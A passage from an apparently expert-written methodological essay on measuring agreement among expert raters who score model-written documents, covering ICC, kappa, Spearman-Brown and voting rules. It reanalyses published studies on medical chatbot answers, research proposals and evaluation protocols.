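The second study, *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), covers research proposals by computer science students. Two instructors independently graded each of 55 drafts on 36 criteria, most of which had two or three possible scores. Weighted agreement averaged 0.787, and alpha averaged 0.198.

The weighted agreement of 0.787 is less impressive than it looks, because it counts near misses as partial agreement and, unlike weighted kappa, is not corrected for chance. With quadratic weights on a scale from 0 to 2, two instructors who differed by one point on every draft would have a weighted agreement of 0.75.

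Zyska and colleagues argue that the low alpha is misleading because more than 90% of cases got the same score on several criteria. This probably explains part of the gap between weighted agreement and alpha, which were 0.83 and 0.00 for the criteria on basic information about the proposal. But it can't fully explain the low alpha. If more than 90% of the scores on a criterion are the same, two graders must agree at least 80% of the time. On the seven methodology criteria, weighted agreement averaged 0.62 and alpha 0.18, so the instructors must have really disagreed on at least some of them.

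The other reading is that alpha is right and the drafts were too similar for the instructors to tell apart. The students had the guidelines and grading criteria before they started, so most of them would have included the required parts. High raw agreement is enough for an instructor who only wants to confirm that the parts are there, but not for one who wants to rank the students on those criteria, because the drafts differ so little on them.

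An evaluator can find out why alpha is low by adding a few documents with known faults, such as protocols with the control removed. If the raters all catch the faults, they can recognize them, and alpha was low because such faults were rare in the original documents. If they don't, the low alpha reflected unreliable ratings. The evaluator should exclude the altered documents when calculating the published reliability, since a few obviously bad ones can make any panel look reliable.

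Combining rare faults into a single yes-or-no judgment also helps. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal (2026) had three experts check 85 exam questions for 13 kinds of flaw. Many flaws were so rare that kappa was close to zero, negative or impossible to calculate, so the researchers also recorded whether each question had any flaw. By majority vote, 50 of the 85 did, which meant both answers were common.

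### What averaging does

In the six-document table, averaging five scores raised the agreement ICC from 0.35 to 0.73. The raters didn't agree any better than before, but their errors partly canceled. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the table, 5 × 0.354 / (1 + 4 × 0.354) = 0.73.

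The formula is also a quick way to check a published result. In *Feasibility and exploratory assessment of large language models for pediatric dentistry queries*, Khanagar, Al-Ehaideb and colleagues (2026) collected answers from three chatbots to 15 questions that parents might ask. Pediatric dentists scored the answers on separate scales for accuracy, overall quality and reliability of the information. The ICC was 0.26 for a single examiner and 0.90 for the examiners' average, which the study describes as excellent.

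The study had only three examiners. With a single-examiner ICC of 0.26, the average of their three ratings would have an ICC of 0.51. Reaching 0.90 would take about 26 examiners.

The most likely explanation is that the software treated 27 columns of scores as 27 raters. Three examiners, three chatbots and three scales make 27 combinations, and the study reports an average for each. 27 raters would also fit the confidence intervals, which run from 0.14 to 0.48 for one examiner and from 0.82 to 0.96 for the average. The study doesn't mention this. If it happened, even the 0.26 doesn't measure agreement between examiners, because the calculation mixed scores for different chatbots and from scales with different maximums.

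Khanagar and colleagues also reported that about 95% of the differences between any two examiners' scores would be expected to fall within 1.6 to 1.8 points in either direction. The researchers compare this with the quality scale, which runs from 1 to 5 and on which every chatbot averaged above 4. A difference of that size is large on such a scale.

Koo and Li explain that the choice of which ICC to report depends on how people will use the scores. If the panel's average decides which protocols are good enough, the ICC for the average is relevant. If a laboratory will later have one specialist check each new protocol, the ICC for a single rater is relevant, even though the study had five raters. Publishing both ICCs lets readers check the calculation.

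### Negative values and confidence intervals

An estimated ICC can be negative, even though the share of variance it estimates can't be, because the calculation subtracts the residual mean square from the documents' mean square. If the documents' mean square in the table were 0.5 instead of 4.0, the estimated variance between documents would be (0.5 − 0.8)/5 = −0.06, and ICC(3,1) would be −0.08. Liljequist and colleagues describe a negative ICC as a bad estimate that can occur by chance, especially with few documents. In practice, it means that the scores give no evidence that the raters can tell the documents apart.

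Aydin and colleagues had three experts rate how well each of 85 exam questions matched what students were supposed to learn. All three gave the same rating to only one question. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.089 for a single expert's ratings and 0.226 for the average of all three. These values are consistent with each other, since the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.227 for a panel of three.

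The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true ICC, ran from −0.010 to 0.210 for one expert and from −0.031 to 0.440 for the average. Both intervals include zero, so the experts might not have been able to distinguish the questions at all, and even the upper ends count as poor on Koo and Li's scale. Aydin and colleagues used the experts' majority vote as the standard for judging three models on the same task. Because that standard was so unreliable, a model could easily disagree with it without being wrong.

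The interval for the six-document table is even wider. ICC(2,1) is 0.35, with an interval from about 0.07 to 0.81. ICC(2,5) is 0.73, with an interval from about 0.26 to 0.95. Koo and Li recommend applying the verbal labels to the whole interval, so the reliability of the panel's average could be anything from poor to excellent. They suggest at least 30 varied documents and three raters where possible. The table demonstrates the arithmetic, but six documents are far too few to establish how reliable a panel is.

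### Choosing a statistic

The evaluator should start from what the scores are for, then choose the statistic that matches.

| Purpose or type of data | Statistic | Value in the six-document table |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking documents by the panel's average, when every rater scores every document | Consistency ICC for the average, ICC(3,5) | 0.80 |
| Comparing the panel's average with a threshold | Agreement ICC for the average, ICC(2,5) | 0.73 |
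| Having one rater do the job in the future | ICC(3,1) for ranking, ICC(2,1) for a threshold | 0.44 and 0.35 |
| Numerical scores, some of them missing | Krippendorff's alpha for interval data, or an ICC for incomplete designs | 0.30 for alpha |
| Categories or yes-or-no answers | Exact agreement and Fleiss' kappa | 35% and 0.16 |

If one answer or score makes up most of the data, the evaluator should also report how often raters gave each one. For yes-or-no answers, AC1 is useful alongside kappa, though it is a poor replacement. For numerical scores, the average difference between two raters' scores is also worth reporting because it stays meaningful when the documents are alike. This difference is 1.1 points in the six-document table.

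For the 20 coated-steel protocols, I would report ICC(2,5) for each criterion, because a laboratory needs to know whether a protocol is good enough to use. I would also report ICC(2,1) and confidence intervals for both. The evaluator should choose the statistics before seeing any scores and publish every rater's private scores, so that readers who prefer another statistic can calculate it.

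## How much expert raters agree in published studies

When experts separately score the same model-written documents for quality, they often agree only weakly. Published agreement figures range from about 0.1 to 0.98, apart from a negative intraclass correlation (ICC) in one lung cancer study, which a later section examines. Part of the variation comes from the choice of statistic, since agreement figures are normally higher for a panel's average score than for a single rater's. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the documents, the criteria and how the raters worked.

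### Studies with low or middling agreement

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior specialists and a chatbot answered the same questions from patients with diabetes about interpreting their glucose sensor readings. Three of the specialists then rated each of the 288 answers on six criteria, without knowing who had written it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for overall quality was 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three. For accuracy it was only 0.09 and 0.22, so even the three-person average was a poor guide to which answers were more accurate.

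An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI system loads to do a particular kind of task. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored each of 75 medical research skills from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single expert's scores was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.49. The two scores for a skill differed by 14 points on average and by 51 in one case. The scores labeled "Expert 1" came from two people who divided the skills between them, and any difference in their severity could have lowered the ICC.

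In *AnalyticsGPT*, Ly, Cheirmpos and colleagues (2026) had two specialists score answers to 84 scientometric questions, which are questions about research itself, such as who the most cited neuroscientists at a university are. The specialists scored the answers on four criteria. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.14 to 0.34 across the criteria for the researchers' main system and from 0.46 to 0.54 for a simpler baseline system.

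In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) took model-written summaries of cancer research and made two worse versions of each, which left out important information or included irrelevant details. Three experts then ranked the three versions by relevance, which should have been relatively easy. Their linear weighted kappa was just 0.11, and they agreed on 40% of the rankings. If the 40% is how often two experts gave a summary the same rank, guessing would have given 33%.

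Two studies had experts rate research ideas. In *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao et al., 2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals written by nine systems. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.56 over seven criteria, and the researchers call this kind of scoring inherently subjective. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2024) tested ideas that models had developed from a single keyword. When six experts rated the feasibility of ideas about differential equations, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for their average rating was 0.45. This implies an ICC of about 0.12 for one expert, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

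### Splitting the ratings in half

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, November 2026) measured agreement in an earlier study by Si and colleagues, in which experts rated research ideas from people and from a language model. The reanalysis covered 228 ratings of 98 ideas, half of them written by people. Of these ideas, 67 had two ratings, 30 had three and one had four.

The researchers used the split-half method because different people had rated different ideas, which ruled out an ICC for a crossed design. For each idea, they randomly divided the ratings into two groups and averaged each group. If an idea had ratings of 4, 6 and 7, for example, the first group might contain the 6 and the second the 4 and 7, which average 5.5.

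Doing this for every idea produced two lists of 98 scores. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the lists, which is 1 if the ideas rank in the same order in both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Because the result depends on which ratings go into which group, they repeated the process 2,000 times and averaged the correlations.

Agreement averaged 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. Most ideas had only two ratings, so these figures mainly compare one reviewer with another. Yu and colleagues estimated the reliability of all the ratings together by applying the Spearman-Brown formula for twice as many ratings (*n* = 2), which gives 0.42 for novelty and 0.22 for feasibility. They call the adjustment approximate, partly because the two groups weren't always the same size. The 95% interval for feasibility runs from −0.17 to 0.47, so the reviewers may not have agreed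 at all about which ideas were more feasible.

### Studies with high agreement

In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three rheumatologists scored 140 informed-consent texts, which tell patients about a treatment's benefits, risks and alternatives. A language model wrote half of the texts and physicians wrote the other half. The ICC for the raters' average ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 across 13 items. The lowest value matches the three-rater figure for overall quality in the diabetes study.

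For *DeepSurvey-Bench* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students and an experienced researcher scored 40 model-written literature surveys on seven criteria. The kappa for each pair of raters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85, which is very high for an unweighted kappa. If the scores were spread evenly over three points of the scale, two raters with a kappa of 0.82 would have given exactly the same score 88% of the time. That much agreement is surprising on criteria such as the depth of a survey's critical analysis, so the raw scores would be worth checking.

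*From Intention to Implementation* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an older study, reports an even higher figure. It describes a system that designs and runs computer-based biomedical research, and it assesses the system's protocols on five criteria, including correctness and level of detail. Experts checked an automated judge's verdicts and agreed with them at a kappa of 0.95. This figure does not measure how well the experts agreed with each other.

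### The published figures

The table groups studies by statistic because values of different statistics can't be ranked against each other. In the first table of coated-steel scores, for instance, rater E always scored one point below rater A. Their scores have a correlation of 1 but an unweighted kappa of −0.23.

| Study | Documents | Raters | Criterion | Statistic | Individual raters | Panel's average |
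|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 288 answers to diabetes questions | 3 per answer | Overall quality | ICC | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Guo and colleagues | The same answers | 3 per answer | Accuracy | ICC | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Hou and colleagues | 75 medical research skills | 2 per skill | Overall quality | ICC | 0.30 | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | Ideas about differential equations | 6 | Feasibility | ICC | – | 0.45 |
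| Xie and colleagues | 140 informed-consent texts | 3 | 13 separate items | ICC | – | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Ly and colleagues | Main system's answers to 84 questions | 2 | 4 separate criteria | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.14 to 0.34 | – |
| Ly and colleagues | Baseline's answers to the same questions | 2 | 4 separate criteria | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.46 to 0.54 | – |
| Stenzl and colleagues | Cancer research summaries | 3 per summary | Relevance | Linear weighted kappa | 0.11 | – |
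| Zhang and colleagues | 40 literature surveys | 3 | 7 separate criteria | Cohen's kappa | 0.78 to 0.89 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | Biomedical protocols | Experts and an automated judge | Protocol quality | Kappa | Up to 0.95, with the judge | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 research proposals | 2 | Average of 7 criteria | Pearson correlation | 0.56 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 98 research ideas | 2 to 4 per idea | Feasibility | Split-half correlation | 0.12 | 0.22 |
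| Yu and colleagues | The same ideas | 2 to 4 per idea | Novelty | Split-half correlation | 0.26 | 0.42 |

(For the split-half study, the "individual" figures are approximate, because some halves contain two ratings.)

### When an automated judge seems to agree better than an expert

Some researchers use the experts' agreement with each other as a benchmark for an automated judge. Hou and colleagues report an ICC of 0.45 between their automated system and the experts' consensus, which was usually the average of two experts' scores. They point out that this exceeds the ICC of 0.30 between the experts.

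But the comparison favors the system. An average of two scores contains less random error than either score alone, so almost any competent rater will agree better with the average. If two experts' scores have a correlation of *r*, a third expert of the same kind should have this correlation with their average:

*r* / √((1 + *r*)/2)

With *r* = 0.30, the result is 0.37. The system's 0.45 is still higher, but its confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.61, so it may be no better than a third expert.

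The same correction changes the conclusion for research proposals. Liu and colleagues found that their three best automated judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts, which the researchers consider comparable to the correlation of 0.56 between the experts. But a third expert would be expected to correlate at about 0.63 with that average, so the automated judges did slightly worse than another expert probably would have.

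### How much the documents differ

There is direct evidence that differences between documents help explain why agreement varies, and mixed evidence about whether concrete criteria do. Checking someone else's verdict and conferring with other raters may also affect agreement, but in these studies that is still conjecture.

The diabetes study provides the clearest evidence of how differences between documents affect measured agreement. When Guo and colleagues analyzed all the answers together, the single-rater ICC was 0.27. With the same raters and criteria, it was 0.15 for the chatbot's answers alone and 0.05 for the clinicians' answers alone.

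The chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 for overall quality, and the clinicians' averaged 3.58. If the published standard deviations describe individual ratings, this gap accounts for roughly three-quarters of the estimated variation in quality between answers. The raters mostly agreed that the chatbot's answers were better than the clinicians', but they agreed much less about which of the chatbot's answers were best.

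The individual criteria show almost the same pattern. Where the chatbot had a bigger lead, agreement was generally higher.

| Criterion | Chatbot's lead, in points | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| Actionability | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Personalization | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Clarity | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The scientometric study also used the same raters, questions and scoring guide for both systems, and found higher agreement on the baseline's answers than on the main system's. The baseline's answers were more uneven. Their validity scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 1.15, compared with 0.75 for the main system, though these figures include automated judges' scores. The baseline also had five critical failures to retrieve data, compared with one for the main system, and two specialists can easily agree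 that an answer with missing data is bad.

In the informed-consent study, the item with an ICC of 0.98 was probably the one about alternative treatments, judging from the order of the items. The model's texts had a median score of 5 on that item and the physicians' texts had a median of 1, so raters hardly needed fine judgment to tell them apart.

The oncology summaries are the main evidence against this explanation, because Stenzl and colleagues deliberately made the versions different and the experts still barely agreed. The differences were detectable, since five language models that ranked the same summaries had a kappa of 0.36 with each other. Perhaps the experts noticed the differences but disagreed about how much they mattered, in which case making documents different would do little to raise agreement.

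The coated-steel panel could have a high ICC on protocols from one excellent system and one terrible one, yet still be unable to tell which of two excellent systems is better.

### How concrete the criterion is

Rovera and colleagues' experts agreed more closely on which research design a paper used than on how well the researchers had applied it. The pattern was similar in the oncology study, where experts from a single pool ranked summaries by relevance and checked whether individual facts matched the original paper. Kappa was between 0.36 and 0.43 for the facts and 0.11 for relevance.

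The two figures are hard to compare directly because they come from different kinds of kappa. The researchers also introduced errors into some of the facts and excluded facts that experts marked "unable to judge". Both steps could have raised agreement on the facts, regardless of how concrete the criterion was.

In the diabetes study, by contrast, raters agreed far more on empathy than on accuracy, even though empathy leaves much more to personal taste. The accuracy criterion was fairly concrete: whether an answer interpreted the glucose data and used the numbers correctly. One possible reason is that the answers contained few serious mistakes. Raters flagged a major safety concern in less than 1% of ratings, and the median accuracy score was 4 for both the chatbot and the clinicians.

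The scientometric results are also inconsistent on whether concrete criteria help raters agree. For the main system, agreement was 0.34 on verifiability, the more concrete criterion, which mostly concerns whether claims have references, and 0.14 on validity, which concerns whether they interpret the data correctly. For the baseline, the figures were almost identical, at 0.48 and 0.47. Concrete criteria may well make agreement easier, but they can't help raters distinguish documents that are nearly the same.

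### Whether raters judge afresh or check a verdict

The kappa of 0.95 in the 2024 protocol study may be so high because the experts were checking existing verdicts. An expert who sees a verdict first can accept it unless they notice a reason not to, while one who starts from a blank form has to decide what to look for, how serious each fault is and which score fits.

This is plausible, but none of these studies compared the two procedures on the same documents. The high figure could also mean that the judge was usually right or that the questions had obvious answers. An evaluator could test for influence by showing the judge's verdicts to only a random half of the experts. If that half agreed with the judge much more often than the rest, the verdicts would have influenced them. Until someone runs that test on a particular judge, an evaluator who wants independent evidence should hide its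 verdicts from the panel.

### Whether raters conferred

The rheumatologists who scored informed-consent texts first had two hours of training, which included practice scoring and discussions of what the scores meant. They then rated the study's texts independently. If the items are in the same order as the criteria, the averaged ICC was 0.85 for both logical coherence and writing style, even though the model's and the physicians' texts scored about equally on these. Training could have given the raters a shared standard for these rather subjective qualities, but rheumatologists may also have similar expectations of consent texts without it.

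Hou and colleagues blame the low agreement in their study on the lack of similar calibration sessions. They didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because agreement differed widely between two kinds of skill that were both rated without calibration sessions. The experts also assigned each skill to one of four categories, from ready for production to reject. The experts all chose the same category for 14 of the 15 skills for designing protocols, but for none of the 15 skills for academic writing.

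Discussing the actual documents, instead of training on practice ones, doesn't reliably raise agreement either. In *TASTE*, agreement between separate pairs of researchers was no higher overall after discussion. The studies with high agreement don't show whether calibration works. In their account of the survey ratings, Zhang and colleagues mention a shared scoring guide but no training or discussion. An evaluator could test calibration by randomly assigning experts to panels with and without it, then having both panels score the same documents.

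## What the scores of five raters can and cannot establish

Averaging five scores partly makes up for the weak agreement between individual experts, but having only five raters limits what an average or a vote can establish.

### What averaging five scores adds

Suppose each score has two parts: the average that a very large group of such raters would give the document, and the rater's departure from that average. If the first part has variance *d* and the second has variance *e*, the reliability of one rater is *r* = *d* / (*d* + *e*).

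Averaging *n* raters leaves *d* unchanged. If the raters' departures are unrelated, the variance of their average is *e*/*n*, so the reliability of the panel's average is:

*R* = *d* / (*d* + *e*/*n*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *d* + *e* turns *d* into *r* and *e* into 1 − *r*. The result is the Spearman-Brown formula used earlier:

*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

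| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of five raters' average | Chance that five raters order two documents correctly | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 70% | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 77% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 81% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 87% | 4 |

The "correct" order is the one a very large panel would give. The percentages assume that both parts of the scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%.

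Single-rater reliabilities between 0.1 and 0.3 are common in published studies. At a reliability of 0.2, the average scores of two separate five-person panels would correlate at about 0.56, so a second panel might rank the documents quite differently.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability:

*n* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

For the panel's average score to reach a reliability of 0.80, it needs 8 raters if one rater's reliability is 0.35, and 23 if it is 0.15. Each rater on the coated-steel panel costs $1,200 for 20 protocols, so expanding from 5 raters to 8 would add $3,600, and expanding from 5 to 23 would add $21,600. Given these costs, it is worth trying to rewrite a vague criterion before adding raters.

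The formula counts errors that all the raters share as part of the real difference between documents, so a high result doesn't rule out such errors.

### How far apart two averages have to be

Reliability describes a whole set of documents. For one document, the more useful figure is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the panel's average and the average a very large panel would give. In the earlier table of six documents, the estimated variance was 0.37 for severity and 0.80 for the residual, so the standard error of one document's average is:

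√((0.37 + 0.80) / 5) = 0.48

Document D1 averaged 4.0. The 95% interval for its large-panel average runs from about 3.0 to 5.0, which covers everything from middling to excellent.

Comparing two documents is a little easier if the same people scored both, because severity cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other. Only the residual remains, once for each document:

√(2 × 0.80 / 5) = 0.57

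If a different panel had scored each document, severity wouldn't have canceled and the standard error would have been 0.68.

D1 averaged 4.0 and D2 averaged 3.0, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so a large panel might consider them equally good. Two averages in this table have to differ by about 1.2 points before the interval excludes zero. Only 4 of the 15 pairs differ by that much (D1 and D5, each compared with D3 and D6).

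This interval assumes that the residual is about the same size for every document. The scores for D1 and D2 alone give a much wider interval, from −1.3 to 3.3, because rater A scored D1 four points above D2 while rater B scored it one point below.

Having the same raters score both systems doesn't remove every effect of the raters' differences. Suppose one system writes terse protocols and another spells out every step. A technician might consistently score the second system's protocols a point higher, while a microbiologist scores them half a point lower. Subtracting one system's scores from the other's doesn't cancel these preferences, because they affect the difference between the systems and not the overall level of the scores. Five other raters might have a different mix of preferences and favor the other system.

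### When five experts vote

Some panels vote instead of scoring, for example on which of two protocols is better. A sign test gives the probability, called the *p-value*, that coin flips would produce a vote at least as lopsided as the panel's in either direction. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. A unanimous vote of five has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so five voters cannot meet this threshold even when they all agree. A unanimous vote of six meets it, with a p-value of 0.031.

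An interval for the share of all such experts who would vote the same way is more informative.

| Vote | Two-sided p-value | 95% interval for the share of experts who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.06 | 48% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 28% to 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 1.00 | 15% to 95% |

So a panel can vote four to one even when most experts hold the opposite view. These intervals also assume that the evaluator picked the five raters at random from the population of experts, which almost never happens.

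If 45% of experts would object to a document, five chosen at random would all accept it about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Unanimous acceptance by a panel of five therefore can't rule out concerns among nearly half of the field.

Evaluators often collect many votes from a few experts. Suppose five experts each compare 20 pairs of protocols, and choose system X 18, 16, 14, 10 and 7 times. X wins 65 of 100 votes. If the votes were independent, the 95% interval for X's share would run from 55% to 74%, a clear win. But the votes come from only five people, whose individual rates range from 35% to 90%, and an interval calculated from those five rates runs from 37% to 93%. The narrower interval is wrong if the evaluator wants to know what experts in general prefer.

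### Rules that require all five to agree

Test designers met this problem decades ago. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed having experts rate each item on a draft test as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The designer then calculates a *content validity ratio*:

(number who say "essential" − half the panel) / half the panel

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the item essential and 0 if exactly half do. Lawshe kept an item only if coin flips would produce at least that many "essential" votes at most 5% of the time. On a panel of five, all five had to vote "essential". Mary Lynn's 1986 rule for nursing research, in which experts judge whether items are relevant, also requires unanimity from panels of five or fewer.

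Unanimity passes here but fails the sign test above because Lawshe's test is one-sided. It counts only votes in favor of an item, so the probability of a unanimous result by chance is (1/2)⁵ = 0.031 instead of 0.0625. A one-sided test is reasonable for an evaluator who will keep the essential items and drop the rest. An evaluator comparing two systems usually needs the two-sided test, since either could win.

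Lawshe didn't explain how a colleague had calculated the table of required ratios. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe’s Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) set out to correct and expand it. *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) found that the original was almost entirely right and the correction wrong. Wilson and colleagues had misread the output of a spreadsheet function, which made their exact calculations one expert short for every panel size. For a panel of five, this gave a threshold of four votes instead of five, and five coin flips produce at least four heads 19% of the time. Wilson and colleagues' new table used an approximation without the adjustment it needs for whole numbers of people, so its thresholds were also too low.

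In the exact table, the smallest panel that allows a dissenter has 8 members, 7 of whom must agree. A panel of 10 needs 9 votes, a panel of 20 needs 15, and a panel of 40 needs 26. Adding a member can raise the required share, as it does from 10 of 13 (77%) to 11 of 14 (79%).

*Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (Polit, Beck and Owen, 2007) gives a more lenient rule. After adjusting for chance agreement, it concludes that an item shows evidence of good content validity when three or more experts rate it and a share of at least 0.78 consider it relevant. An item that four out of five experts consider relevant passes, with a share of 0.80.

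The disagreement is about which mistake matters more. The table compares an item that half of experts support with one that 80% support.

| Rule | Chance that the evenly split item passes | Chance that the item with 80% support passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 74% |
| 7 of 8 | 4% | 50% |
| 15 of 20 | 2% | 80% |

Requiring unanimity from five people keeps out nearly all the doubtful items but also rejects two-thirds of the items that 80% of experts support. Requiring only four votes lets through about a fifth of the items on which experts are evenly split. With a panel of five, no threshold avoids both problems.

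These rules can help an evaluator choose items for a scoring sheet, but they can't show that the panel will score those items well. For example, five raters can all agree that a protocol needs the right controls and still fail to notice that one is missing.

### Faults that all five miss

Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of spotting a particular fault, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If each of 20 protocols contains one such fault, the panel will miss about three of them.

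| Chance that one expert spots the fault | Chance that all five miss it | Experts needed for a 95% chance that someone spots it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

The 10% row is not far-fetched. Only one of the ten NASA scientists described earlier set out to check whether citations were correct.

How the evaluator combines the reports matters as much as the number of experts. If each of the five has a 30% chance of spotting the fault, at least one spots it 83% of the time, but a majority does so only 16% of the time. A majority vote would therefore discard most of the correct reports. Averaging has a similar effect, since a protocol that gets a 1 from one rater and a 5 from each of the other four still averages 4.2. The evaluator should have someone check every serious fault that any rater reports.

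If the experts have the same habits, the panel is more likely to miss a problem than the table suggests. Suppose 30% of experts always check for leftover disinfectant and the rest never do. Five experts chosen at random would all miss the problem 17% of the time. But if the five come from one laboratory where everyone follows the same routine, either all of them check or none do, so all five would miss it 70% of the time.

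### Working back from agreement to accuracy

Evaluators often know how well the raters agree but not how often they're right. Under strict assumptions, they can estimate accuracy from agreement. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and each rater picks the correct one with probability *p*. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

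*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving this for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree 58% of the time, each is right (1 + √(2 × 0.58 − 1)) / 2 = 70% of the time. The majority of five such raters is right 84% of the time.

| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 60% | 68% |
| 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 68% | 80% | 94% |
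| 82% | 90% | 99% |

A panel can be fairly accurate even when its raters seem to agree barely more often than they would by chance. But inferring accuracy from agreement depends on several assumptions. Every question must have a correct answer, which isn't so when experts disagree about whether novelty matters more than feasibility. All the raters must be equally accurate on every question, and their mistakes must be unrelated. They must also be right more than half the time, because raters who are right only 30% of the time agree just as often as raters who are right 70% of the time.

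Shared blind spots do the most damage because they make a panel less accurate while making it look more accurate. Suppose that on 20% of the protocols every rater gives the same wrong answer because they all overlook the same problem. On the other 80%, each rater is right 70% of the time, independently of the rest. Two raters now agree on 66% of the protocols, compared with 58% if there were no blind spot and each were right 70% of the time on all of them. From the 66% agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 79% for one rater and 93% for the majority, but the true figures are 56% and 67%. Even with 1,000 raters who share the blind spot, the majority couldn't be right on more than 80% of the protocols.

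If the majority catches far fewer planted faults than the formula predicts, the estimate of accuracy is probably too high.

### More documents or more raters

An evaluator who can pay for 100 ratings could have five people score the same 20 documents or give each person a different 20. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which kind of plan is better.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents. Fifteen systems translated into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated every system's version of each document.

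The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured how often one simulated study confirmed another, meaning that every statistically significant difference between systems in the first went in the same direction in the second. One rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings each on half as many documents. Having the same person rate all the systems' versions of a document also helped, because it cancels differences in how harshly people rate. For German, this roughly doubled the stability of the rankings.

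The translators' agreement helps explain why using more documents was useful. Riley and colleagues compared how pairs of translators ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On single documents, tau averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that two translators shared, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85, because much of the disagreement was about particular documents and averaged out.

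Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) give the opposite advice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They studied models that predict people's ratings, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is. They used real ratings to simulate two models, one whose answers followed the same pattern as people's and one whose answers were slightly distorted. They then calculated how much data an evaluator would need to detect that the first was better.

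Whether it was better to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items depended on the measure. When the measure was the average distance between a model's mean answer and people's mean answer, it was better to collect more ratings for fewer items, and even 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each. Another measure counted the items on which each model came closer to people's answers, and for that one it was better to rate more items. A small shift in an item's ratings always changes the distance, but often doesn't change which model is closer.

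*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to categorical ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to separate the models on at least one measure, but this almost always took more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, write in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that one, three or five raters per item are often not enough. They recommend more items to check whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters to capture the full range of opinion.

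So the two sides disagree less than it seems. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by average score, as most expert panels do, and their result is more relevant for that purpose. But their translators were trained specialists, and they mention earlier work which found that at least 15 ratings per item were needed when the raters were non-expert crowd workers. They also never had more than three ratings of a document, so they couldn't test what ten would add.

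The most important problem for a panel of five is that the same few people produce all the ratings, and neither side fully dealt with it. Riley and colleagues drew all their simulated studies from the same six or seven translators, so they couldn't test whether new translators would rank the systems the same way. Homan and colleagues treated each rating as independent of the same person's ratings of other items, which they list as a limitation.

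### When the same people rate everything

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this using a bootstrap, a method that creates new datasets by repeatedly drawing from an existing one. In one of the paper's datasets, each of 123 people rated the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers first drew a new group of raters for each conversation, as if ratings of different conversations came from unrelated people. They also tried drawing one group and keeping it for all the conversations, as in a real panel.

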